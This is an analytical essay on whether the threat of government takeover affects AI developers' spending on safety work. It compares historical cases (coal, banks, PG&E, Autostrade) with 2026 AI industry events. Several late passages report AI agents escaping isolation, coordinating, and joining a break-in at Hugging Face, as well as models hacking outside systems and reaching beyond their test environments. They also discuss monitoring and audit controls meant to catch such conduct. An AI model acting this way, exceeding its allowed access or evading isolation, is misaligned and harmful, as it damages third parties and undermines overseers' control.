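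This rule would protect safety spending better than a duty to balance competing interests, if the budget counted as a safety issue. The committee's listed powers cover procedures, protective measures and releases, but not how much money or computing power goes to research. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, says the mission no longer comes first in business decisions that don't count as safety issues.

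The nonprofit's independence is also doubtful. Critics of the company point out in *OpenAI Report Card* that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

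The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within four days after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors responsible left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. The episode shows that directors need employees' support to use their formal powers, but it doesn't show how employees would react to a dispute about safety.

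None of these arrangements would bind the state after a takeover. The nonprofit controls OpenAI only while it holds a special class of shares, according to its agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), and Anthropic's trust likewise depends on a share that the government might seize. Trustees and nonprofit directors can defend safety work while the company is private, but whether that work survives a takeover depends on τ.

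### Mission statements and commercial interest

Sceptics think developers' stated values follow their commercial interests. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the change to the 2024 version, which cut several sentences down to a promise that AGI would benefit all of humanity. Yet in 2025, under pressure from two attorneys general, OpenAI accepted a binding rule on safety decisions. Adding safety to a mission statement or removing it is therefore weak evidence of what a company will spend on it.

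A promise is better evidence that a developer values safety for its own sake if keeping it would mean giving something up. In 2018 OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A careful state project might have qualified, and keeping the pledge would then have meant giving up OpenAI's own lead so that another owner could build AGI safely. According to Euronews (2026), the new statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 leaves out the pledge. The Delaware conditions still require the company to follow the principles of the 2018 document, so the pledge may still have some legal force. But the omission suggests that OpenAI's managers now place less value on safety work that would benefit someone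 else's project.

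## What happened to safety in other industries where firms faced a takeover?

Governments have taken over mines, railways, banks and toll roads, often after giving the owners plenty of warning, so we can use these cases to check the theory. Some owners could do little to keep their property. A British mine owner in 1946, for example, could not have prevented nationalization by running a safer pit. The theory predicts that owners in this position will do less work with long-term benefits. For other firms, the threat depended on their conduct. An American bank, for instance, can keep the government out by holding more capital. The theory predicts that these firms will do more of whatever officials measure.

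### British coal and rail

The British government took over the coal mines on 1 January 1947. The owners had expected it since July 1945, when the Labour Party won a general election after promising to nationalize the industry. A permanent improvement in ventilation made just after the election would have been worth little to them unless the compensation covered it, because at a discount rate of 10% they would have received only 14% of its value in the 18 months or so before the state took over.

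It is hard to tell whether owners neglected safety for this reason. Public ownership had been a possibility since 1919, when a narrow majority of a royal commission under the judge John Sankey recommended it. By March 1945, four months before the election, a government committee of mining engineers had found that British pits lagged well behind German and Dutch ones in layout and machinery. Decades of worry about nationalization may have contributed to this gap, but so did weak demand between the wars, the small size of many companies and wartime shortages. The poor state of the mines was also one of the main arguments for nationalizing them, so neglect may also have increased the threat of nationalization.

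Accident records from the last months of private ownership are also hard to interpret. The government had directed the mines since 1942, so the owners did not make all the decisions that affected safety. Inspectors enforced detailed rules, and the pits were short of young workers after the war. A change in the number of deaths could reflect any of these factors as well as the coming takeover.

Britain's private train operators have faced a more orderly takeover since the Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act became law in November 2024. The government takes over each operator's services when the contract ends, regardless of the operator's safety record. It began with South Western Railway in May 2025. The owners receive no compensation, because they had no right to the services after the contract ended.

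A train operator owns fewer assets that it could neglect than a mine owner did. The state already owned the tracks and signals, and leasing companies own most of the trains. Since the pandemic, the government has also covered the operators' approved costs and paid them a fee, so most of the savings from cutting staff training would go to the government. The main remaining danger is that managers lose interest or skilled staff leave in the final months before the takeover.

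An AI developer's owners pay for its safety work themselves, so they have more to gain from cutting it. The rail arrangement suggests one remedy, which is for the government to pay for upkeep directly while a takeover is pending.

### Chinese farmland

The best measurements of how owners respond to a threat they can hardly avert come from the Chinese villages that Jacoby and colleagues studied. Farmers there used less long-lasting organic fertilizer on plots they were at greater risk of losing. Village leaders reallocated land partly to keep holdings equal as families grew and shrank, and farmers rarely knew when this would happen. For 68% of the plots in a detailed part of the survey, farmers had no idea when their contract would end.

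Farmers responded strongly to the risk of losing a plot. On an average plot, when that risk rose by 10%, organic fertilizer use went with it in the opposite direction, falling by about 3.7%. Spreading this fertilizer took about 8% of the days families spent growing crops, so a farmer who expected to lose a plot could save a good deal of work by spreading less on it.

A second comparison helps to rule out differences between villages. In the survey, 108 households farmed both a plot that the leaders could reallocate and a private plot that the leaders generally left alone. The researchers estimated that a household's demand for organic fertilizer was about 1.40 cubic metres per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare) higher on the private plot. Their separate estimates from the less secure plots implied that removing the risk of loss would add 1.35 cubic metres. The two figures are close, so the risk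 of loss probably explains most of the difference, rather than some other advantage of private plots.

Leaders' promises may have helped a little. On the 89 plots where farmers reported that their contract would last at least another five years, they seemed to use more organic fertilizer and to respond less to the general risk in the village, but these results fell just short of statistical significance. Some farmers may not have believed the promises.

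Farmers at higher risk of losing their land did not cut back on other work that might have lasting benefits. They spent as much time levelling land and cleaning ditches as other farmers, and they rotated their crops as often. Jacoby and colleagues suggest that most maintenance has to be repeated every year, in which case it is not a lasting investment. Crop rotation does improve the soil, but farmers rotated crops on fewer than 10% of plots, so a small effect would be hard to detect. The evidence that insecure owners cut lasting work therefore comes mainly from one kind of fertilizer.

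Villages were mostly responsible for larger investments such as canals and terraces. A village still benefited from a canal when a farmer lost a plot, so it still had a reason to build one. Similarly, a threat to one AI developer would have less effect on alignment research at universities or public institutes.

The farmland study comes closer than the other cases to isolating the threat of losing property, because the farmers did not face prosecution or public anger over the condition of their soil. But some may have kept their plots by lobbying or by pleasing village leaders, and the survey did not record their political connections.

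### American banks after 1991

American banks know in advance what can trigger a takeover by regulators. After many banks failed in the 1980s, Congress passed a law in December 1991 that requires regulators to step in as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public insurance fund. *Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 1998) describes the five capital categories that took effect a year after the law passed. The table leaves out one of the law's ratios for simplicity.

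| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, as a share of assets | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | None |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Recovery plan, limits on growth and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Further limits, including on deposit interest |
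| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Receiver or conservator within 90 days |

A bank's receiver takes control from the owners and sells the bank or winds it up. Shareholders get only what is left after depositors and other creditors are paid, which is usually nothing. Unlike mine owners awaiting nationalization, bank owners can see exactly how close they are to losing the bank and what they must do to keep it.

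Banks' reported capital improved quickly. At the end of 1991, 388 banks holding 10.9% of the industry's assets were undercapitalized to some degree. The number fell to 142 a year later and to 48 by the end of 1993. Over the same two years, the share of the industry's assets held by well-capitalized banks rose from 43% to 96%, and banks' equity capital grew by more than $65 billion, or 28%.

The falling counts make the rules look more effective than they were. The number of banks fell by about 950, so some weak banks probably dropped out of the figures by failing or merging. Profits also rose, and a profitable bank can build capital by keeping its earnings. American Banker's *Upturn Made Plans for Early Intervention Irrelevant* contrasts an early forecast that the rules would affect 325 institutions with a later count of less than 1% of banks, and its title attributes the difference to an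 economic upturn.

To separate these influences, Aggarwal and Jacques compared 2,552 banks with at least $100 million in assets, controlling for each bank's size, profits and membership of a larger group. They used 1991 as a control year because the law passed only at the end of that year. The table applies their estimates to two hypothetical banks, an undercapitalized one with a core capital ratio of 3% and an adequately capitalized one with a ratio of 4.5%. It shows how much more each bank's ratio changed than the pattern for well-capitalized banks would predict.

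| Extra change, in percentage points | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core capital ratio, undercapitalized bank | +1.3 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Core capital ratio, adequately capitalized bank | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Risk-weighted share of assets, undercapitalized bank | +3.7 | −1.6 | −3.7 |
| Risk-weighted share of assets, adequately capitalized bank | +3.7 | −1.5 | −2.4 |

Weak banks were already rebuilding their capital in 1991, so the rules can explain only the additional increase after that. Adequately capitalized banks also built capital faster, although the rules required no action from them. They may have wanted a margin in case a bad year pushed them below the threshold.

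The evidence that banks became less risky is weaker. One measure of risk, the risk-weighted share of assets, rises when a bank holds more assets that regulators consider risky, and regulators use the same weights to calculate the capital ratios that trigger intervention. A bank can therefore improve its ratios by choosing assets with low official weights, even if those assets are riskier than the weights imply. When Aggarwal and Jacques instead measured risk by loans that borrowers had stopped repaying, most of the results were insignificant. Such loans fell at undercapitalized banks in 1993 but rose at adequately capitalized banks in 1992.

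Banks can also overstate their capital. Superior Bank, which failed in 2001, had overvalued the income it expected from loans it had sold to investors. In testimony to Congress about the failure, Federal Financial Analytics (2001), a consultancy, called the capital standards "not a reliable guide for regulatory intervention". The bank rules led many banks to report more capital, and probably to hold more, but a good capital ratio did not prove that a bank was safe.

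The threat may even encourage recklessness at a bank already close to closure. Aggarwal and Jacques cite theoretical work from 1991 by Mark Levonian and by Sally Davies and Douglas McManus, who found that early closure can lead banks to buy riskier assets. Owners who are about to lose everything benefit if a gamble succeeds and lose little more if it fails. An AI developer near a takeover might likewise gamble on a hasty launch if success could restore its position.

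Banks also faced pressures other than the threat of receivership. New international capital standards took full effect at the end of 1992, other parts of the 1991 law came into force, and regulators pressed banks in private. The study measures how banks responded to tightening regulation in which receivership was the final sanction, so it does not show how much they would have done for fear of receivership alone.

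### A six-step threat to PG&E

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) is a shareholder-owned company that supplies power to much of northern and central California. In 2018 one of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed nearly 19,000 buildings. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 with around $30 billion in potential wildfire liabilities.

That autumn PG&E cut off power to more than two million people to keep its lines from starting fires in high winds. The shutoffs infuriated the public. Governor Gavin Newsom blamed them on years of neglect and warned that the state might take over the company. Precautions that inconvenience the public can therefore raise the risk of a takeover, even when they prevent accidents.

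The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, let PG&E leave bankruptcy in 2020 on condition that it accept a new system of penalties. CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process* has six steps:

1. PG&E writes a plan to correct a failing and reports on its progress.
2. CPUC inspects the company more often and questions its managers in public every quarter.
3. An independent monitor oversees the work.
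4. A restructuring officer takes charge of carrying out the plan.
5. CPUC asks a court to appoint a receiver, who would run the business but could not sell it.
6. CPUC reviews PG&E's licence and can revoke it.

PG&E would normally move through the steps in order, but a disaster could put it straight into a later one. For example, a fire that destroyed 1,000 homes or businesses could lead to step two if PG&E appeared to have broken the rules or managed its equipment imprudently. It could lead to step four if CPUC found wilful misconduct or repeated serious violations. Commissioner Clifford Rechtschaffen said he knew of no other American regulator with a similar process, Utility Dive reported.

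The California Legislature's *Golden State Energy Act* (2020) lets the governor set up a nonprofit company, Golden State Energy, which could acquire PG&E by compulsory purchase, but only if CPUC decided PG&E should lose its licence. The new company could take possession once it had deposited the compensation a court thought likely to be due. According to Lake County News' *Governor signs bill giving state protection*, Senator Jerry Hill, who wrote the bill, described it as a backstop in case PG&E failed to become safe and reliable.

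PG&E's shareholders therefore had more protection than a failing bank's, because they would receive compensation and have several chances to correct a problem before a takeover. If the chance of moving from each step to the next were 30%, a company in step one would have only a 0.24% chance of reaching step six. The possibility of skipping steps would raise that figure, but a minor failing would still make a takeover only slightly more likely.

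### Which trees PG&E cut

The process was soon used over trees near power lines, a common cause of fires. PG&E cleared trees and branches along about 1,878 miles of line in 2020, according to CPUC's *Resolution M-4852* (2021). Only 59 of those miles (3.2%) were on the 20 lines that the company ranked as most dangerous in September, or 92 miles (4.9%) under its January ranking. PG&E did some of this work on 161 lines, but most of it was on the less dangerous ones.

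Officials can count miles of cleared line more easily than they can measure the remaining fire risk. PG&E's choice of lines fits the multitask model's prediction that effort will move towards whatever officials can measure. There may be other explanations, such as easier access to the safer lines, and some of the work took place before the six-step process began. But the threat of losing its licence did not lead PG&E to work on the most dangerous lines first.

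CPUC staff uncovered the problem by repeatedly asking for information; PG&E had not reported it. Over several months, the company gave them three different rankings of its lines. The CPUC placed PG&E in step one on 15 April (CPUC 2021). The company then had to explain how it assessed risk, report every 90 days, and have a senior officer confirm that its crews had worked on the most dangerous lines first. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma said that the decision "surely puts PG&E on notice to comply", according to Courthouse News.

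The timeline in CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E* includes several notices from spring 2021 in which PG&E admitted missing inspections. By August, CPUC (2021) was considering whether to move the company to a higher step, partly because of safety incidents that PG&E had reported itself, but it never did. CPUC (2022) let PG&E leave step one on 1 December 2022, after concluding that the company now prioritized its tree work by risk and that crews followed the plan.

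Officials got PG&E to change its practices by closely checking whether the work was being done in the right places, instead of relying on the total number of miles. They did this at the mildest step, and there is no evidence that fear of the sixth step was necessary.

### PG&E's spending and fires

PG&E spent $14.27 billion on preventing wildfires from 2020 to 2022, or about $4.76 billion a year, and $5.21 billion in 2023, according to CPUC's *Resolution SPD-31* (2025). It proposed to spend $4.99 billion in 2024 and $6.56 billion in 2025. These figures begin in 2020, the year the six-step process took effect, so we can't tell from them whether the process raised spending.

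PG&E's shareholders do not bear most of the cost of burying power lines. The company asks the California Public Utilities Commission to let it recover the money through customers' bills, and investors can usually earn a return on approved equipment. This gives PG&E a financial reason to bury lines that will last for decades, even though the state might one day own them. If the state did take over, a court setting compensation could also include the value of the buried lines. Alignment research has neither advantage, so PG&E's large investments are weak evidence that an AI developer facing nationalization would keep paying for lasting safety work.

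In 2025 PG&E's equipment started 57 reportable fires in areas of high fire danger, the fewest since full records began in 2015, according to PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026). That was about 58% below the average for 2019 to 2021. Only one of the 57 reached 10 acres, compared with 11 such fires in 2024 and four in 2023, though the counts of these larger fires are so small that they can change a lot with the weather.

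PG&E attributes the recent decline mainly to two measures that take effect immediately. It shuts off power in dangerous weather, and it has set its lines to switch off within a tenth of a second when something touches them. By contrast, the company estimates that the 567 miles of line it strengthened, buried or removed in 2025 reduced wildfire risk by 5.4%. Both faster measures cause power cuts, so customers bear much of the burden. An AI developer could also reduce danger quickly by restricting a model, but it could lose revenue because its customers, unlike most of PG&E's, can switch to a rival.

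The threat of takeover was one of several pressures on the company:

- **Prosecution.** A gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno in 2010 led to a criminal conviction, and PG&E was on probation from 2017 to January 2022. A court-appointed monitor watched it throughout. RCRC, an association of rural Californian counties, expected CPUC's own safety monitor to do much the same job afterwards.
- **Liability.** By the end of 2025 PG&E had paid $3.3 billion for three fires that began between 2019 and 2022. The largest part, $1.9 billion, was for the Dixie Fire, which started in July 2021, only three months after the company entered step one.
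- **Regulation.** California requires its large private electricity companies to submit plans for preventing wildfires and can fine them for not following the plans, whether or not they face a takeover.

PG&E began using the fast shutoff settings after the Dixie Fire, so the fire explains them at least as well as the six-step process does. A fairer test would compare PG&E with Southern California Edison, which faced similar fires and rules but had no special route to public ownership. The comparison would still be imperfect, because PG&E had a worse record and more to correct.

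### Autostrade and the Genoa bridge

Autostrade per l'Italia runs about half of Italy's toll motorways under a contract with the state, which privatized the company in 1999. On 14 August 2018, its Morandi bridge in Genoa collapsed, killing 43 people. Investigators calculated that structural work on the bridge cost about €1.3 million a year between 1982 and 1999, but only about €23,000 a year after privatization. The earlier figure includes a major repair to one of the towers in the early 1990s, so spending on routine maintenance probably fell less than the total did.

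Fear of a takeover probably did not cause this neglect. Before the collapse, the state had shown little interest in taking back the motorways, and the contract entitled the owners to generous compensation if it did, even if they were at fault. The case fits the theory of incomplete contracts better, because the owners kept the money they saved on maintenance, while drivers bore most of the added danger and could not see the corrosion inside the bridge's concrete.

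Within days of the collapse, the government threatened to cancel the contract. At the end of 2019 it changed the law to reduce the compensation it would owe if it cancelled, from more than €20 billion to about €7 billion by estimates at the time. This left the owners with much more to lose and a weaker negotiating position. In July 2020 they agreed in principle to give up control. A group led by the state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, with the investment firms Blackstone and Macquarie, bought their 88% stake for about €8 billion in May 2022.

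During these negotiations Autostrade replaced its chief executive, hired outside engineers to inspect its bridges and promised to spend more on maintenance. Officials could see all of this, but investigators alleged that some staff had kept softening safety reports about other viaducts after the Genoa collapse. If they were right, the threat of a takeover improved the company's public conduct sooner than it improved its safety reports.

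The bridge collapse, which killed 43 people, simultaneously set off the takeover threat, a criminal investigation, closer inspection and public anger. The company would probably have spent more on maintenance afterwards even if its ownership had been secure. The effect on compensation is clearer. The owners had a contract that protected them well, and the government rewrote its terms after the disaster. AI developers may likewise find that a promise made before an accident is worth much less afterwards.

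### How AI compares

| Case | Trigger | Compensation | Could officials see the safety work? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British coal | An election | Yes, set by a tribunal | Partly, through inspectors | Neglect began before the takeover was certain |
| British rail | End of a contract | None | Largely, through budgets and a regulator | Little reason for operators to cut safety |
| Chinese farms | Village leaders' decisions | None assumed | Not relevant to the decision | Less long-lasting fertilizer |
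| American banks | Published capital levels | Usually nothing | Yes, but the ratio can mislead | More reported capital, mixed evidence on risk |
| PG&E | Repeated safety failures | Yes, set by a court | Miles easily, remaining risk poorly | Work went to safer lines until officials checked, and fires later fell |
| Autostrade | A fatal collapse | Generous, then reduced | Poorly before the collapse | Neglect before the threat, promises of more maintenance after it |

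AI developers know less than banks do about what would trigger a takeover. No law sets a level of danger at which the government must step in, and developers have no score that shows how close they are to a takeover. Banks responded to a clear rule that they could satisfy, whereas a vague threat of nationalization gives developers less reason to improve any particular safeguard. Like the Chinese farmers, developers also cannot prevent some of the possible triggers.

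The farmers are also the closest match for long-term alignment research, because better soil and alignment research both take years to pay off and are hard to sell separately. But fertilizer mainly benefited the farmer who used it. A profit-seeking AI developer may have less reason to fund alignment research, and so less of it to cut.

PG&E's tree clearing is the most useful comparison for visible safety work. Officials could count how much clearing the company did long before they knew whether it was reducing the greatest dangers, and the same is true of many tests of AI models. But PG&E had a ranking of its most dangerous power lines that inspectors could hold it to. There is no agreed ranking of the ways an advanced AI system could fail, so officials would find it much harder to notice a developer working on the wrong ones.

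## What have AI developers done as the prospect of state control grew?

No executive's public statement, leaked document, survey or study appears to link an AI developer's safety budget to the prospect of nationalization. People in the industry do fear nationalization, as Wilkins reported in March 2026 in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, thought it foolish to expect that AI companies could take people's jobs, refuse the military and still stay private. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was uneasy about private companies controlling AI but preferred joint governance to control by the government alone, according to Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*.

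Managers would have good reasons not to say publicly that the prospect of nationalization affects their spending. A company that admitted cutting long-term research because the state might take the results would alarm its researchers. If it admitted paying for audits to avoid nationalization, officials would find the audits less reassuring. The lack of such statements is therefore weak evidence that managers ignore the risk.

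Developers will probably do more safety work that officials can see if they mainly want to reassure them, and less work that takes a long time to produce results if they mainly expect to lose the company.

### The commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly what their models could do. Other companies joined later. Hardly any politicians were proposing to nationalize AI companies at the time, so the commitments show what developers will promise when the main threat is regulation.

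Companies kept some promises much better than others. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using only what the companies had disclosed. On average they met 53% of the indicators, with scores from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that uses machine-written summaries. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Their security may have been better than their scores, because companies have a reason to withhold details of their defences that would help thieves.

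OpenAI scored high, but about half of its safety staff left in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Lab Safety Culture*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave Fortune a similar figure that August for staff working on AGI safety. A developer can therefore do well on public measures while losing the people who do less visible work, even without a threat of nationalization.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

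Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to halt development if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them. It then replaced the promise with non-binding roadmaps and regular public reports on risk. The change weakened its commitment to restraint and added disclosure. It did not visibly change spending, since Anthropic is not known to have ever paused development under the old promise.

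The new policy came out in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, which Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported on 24 February. The threat to use the Defense Production Act could plausibly have made Anthropic's owners less willing to give up sales.

However, Anthropic must have drafted most of the policy before the ultimatum, and dropping the pause gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company made the change because it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead.

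### Asking the state for rules

Developers also asked the government for more oversight in 2026, although not always the kind the government was planning. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules on 2 June, the day after President Trump signed his executive order on advanced AI. That month Anthropic recommended that the world keep open the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that in the same week the company produced a financial filing that assumed no such pause.

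The executive order was milder than the government first planned. A draft from May would have given officials 90 days, not 30, to review a model before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who attributes the delay in signing to objections from industry, including the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser. The public account doesn't show which developers, if any, objected. Any that did were resisting the kind of visibility that should reassure officials, perhaps because they would have lost too many sales during a three-month wait.

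On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement was highly visible but did not commit any company to spend anything or delay a model. Mowshowitz expects outside evaluators to be the only part that Anthropic adopts without waiting for its rivals.

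Developers who ask for state-backed limits could make a government takeover less likely by offering officials a milder alternative, or more likely by conceding that private companies can't stop themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which later statements list under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

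1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

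Much of the monitoring in the first layer is safety work hidden from officials. The other layers exist to check it, so the accord could give developers credit for it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which could make each company less tempted to leave the cost of reassuring officials to the others.

The companies set deadlines on 3 December: 31 December for forming the internal teams and hiring the auditors, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their internal controls, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their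 work.

The accord is a visible change of policy that should bring some new spending, but nobody has published an amount. A developer that already has a safety team could meet the first deadline by giving the team another duty. Hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer very little compared with training a model. Fixing what the auditor finds would be the expensive part, and how much of it developers do will become clear only in 2027.

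It is also unclear what the companies hoped to avoid by signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as self-regulation and notes that it mentions possible future laws. In this respect, the accord resembles the voluntary pollution agreements that firms make under the threat of legislation. The published terms do not mention a change of ownership, so the accord is better evidence that developers respond to the threat of regulation than that they respond to the threat of a takeover.

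### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. It compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, organizations that test AI systems or study how they work. Each organization has an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

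Both arrangements are changes in disclosure. They require developers to give up some confidentiality and staff time, but not to do more research. The arrangements could still improve hidden work, since managers who know an evaluator is reading their monitoring records have a reason to keep the monitoring in order.

In its October review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing unpublished examples, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

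The review fits the prediction that visible work will advance faster than hidden work. Anthropic had begun publishing reports regularly, while the monitoring behind them lagged. But METR did not measure how good the monitoring had been in 2024 or 2025. The monitoring may have been improving quickly, or Anthropic's growing use of its own AI agents may have made it harder.

There is a similar hint about OpenAI. Basu recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Fixing the problems raised in those warnings would have been hidden safety work. But the executives may have ignored the warnings because they were in a hurry to compete, and nothing in Basu's account connects the decision to a possible state takeover.

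### How the conduct compares with the predictions

| Date | Conduct | Visible or hidden? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Commitments to the White House | Mostly visible | Policy and disclosure |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Visible | Policy (less restraint) and disclosure (more) |
| July 2026 | Employees ask for tools to slow AI | Visible | Neither spending nor policy |
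| September 2026 | White House accord | Visible promises about partly hidden controls | Policy, with some spending to follow |
| October 2026 | METR staff work inside Anthropic | Visible, with access to hidden work | Disclosure |
| October 2026 | METR finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Hidden work made partly visible | Disclosure |
| November 2026 | Four assessors work inside OpenAI | Visible, with access to hidden work | Disclosure |

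Most of the changes in 2026 were in disclosure, where the theory predicts the largest rise. The clearest retreat was from a promise of restraint that would have been expensive to keep. None of the changes came with a figure for safety spending, so they don't show whether the total rose or fell.

The record is also biased towards visible work, because outsiders compile it from what companies announce. If every developer had doubled its unannounced alignment research in 2026, the table would look much the same. Some dealings with officials are missing too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leading developers met the government at the White House on 4 August to discuss rules for frontier models, and that smaller companies were annoyed that the rules stayed private.

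### Other explanations and their dates

Competition was intense throughout the period, and it explains the end of Anthropic's pause promise at least as well as the threat of a state takeover does. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by late July many leaders in the field thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Competition does not explain as well why companies let evaluators read confidential material, unless customers reward them for it.

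Anthropic's stock market listing overlaps with the events of autumn 2026. The company announced METR's access 11 days before it published its prospectus and about five weeks before its shares began trading. An outside evaluator can reassure investors as well as officials. But SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* says analysts might judge Anthropic too slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful model. A listing could therefore encourage audits and discourage delay, as a takeover threat would.

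The listing could also make safety spending appear to fall. SAN reports that Anthropic spends almost all its revenue on research and development and expects that share to drop to 65%. If safety kept a constant share of the research budget, safety spending would fall by about a third as a share of revenue, even if the prospect of nationalization had no effect on the company's decisions.

OpenAI, by contrast, postponed its listing. According to Basu, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI still took in its assessors, so an imminent listing can't be the whole reason for accepting them.

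State laws account for much of the disclosure. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, a month before Anthropic replaced its pause promise with more reporting. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. When the six companies promised in September to hire auditors, some of them already knew they would need to within about two years.

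The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most likely immediate cause of the accord. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino links these disclosures to the accord's wording on models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.

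The break-in is hard to treat as a completely separate explanation, though, because it may have pushed developers towards audits partly by making them fear state control. We can't tell from the dates alone how much developers were driven by that fear and how much by a wish to prevent another incident.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI came too late to explain most of what AI developers did. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. By then the accord was seven weeks old and METR's staff were already inside Anthropic. OpenAI announced its assessors at about the same time as the lawsuit, but negotiating four agreements probably took more than a few days, though the company may have expected the lawsuit.

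### A study that could isolate the effect

Researchers could learn more from an unexpected political announcement that raised the takeover hazard for some developers much more than for others. They would compare the change in safety work at the more exposed developers with the change at the less exposed ones:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

A₀ and A₁ are the averages for the exposed developers before and after the announcement, and B₀ and B₁ are the corresponding averages for the other developers. Suppose the exposed developers cut the share of their research computing that goes to long-term alignment from 12% to 9%, while the others cut it from 10% to 9%. The estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2 percentage points. Subtracting the other developers' change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new technique or a shortage of processors.

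President Trump's remarks of 5 June 2026 about taking stakes in AI companies offer an imperfect test of whether the prospect of state control changes safety spending. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI but not Google or Meta. The three named companies also differed in exposure. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that a proposed public fund would have OpenAI donate shares while Anthropic stayed out. But Senator Sanders had proposed public ownership earlier that week, and the Fable 5 restriction hit Anthropic a week later. Research budgets rarely change within a week, so it would be hard to attribute a change in spending to Trump's remarks alone. The prospect of a minority stake would also test developers' fear of losing profits more than their fear of losing the company.

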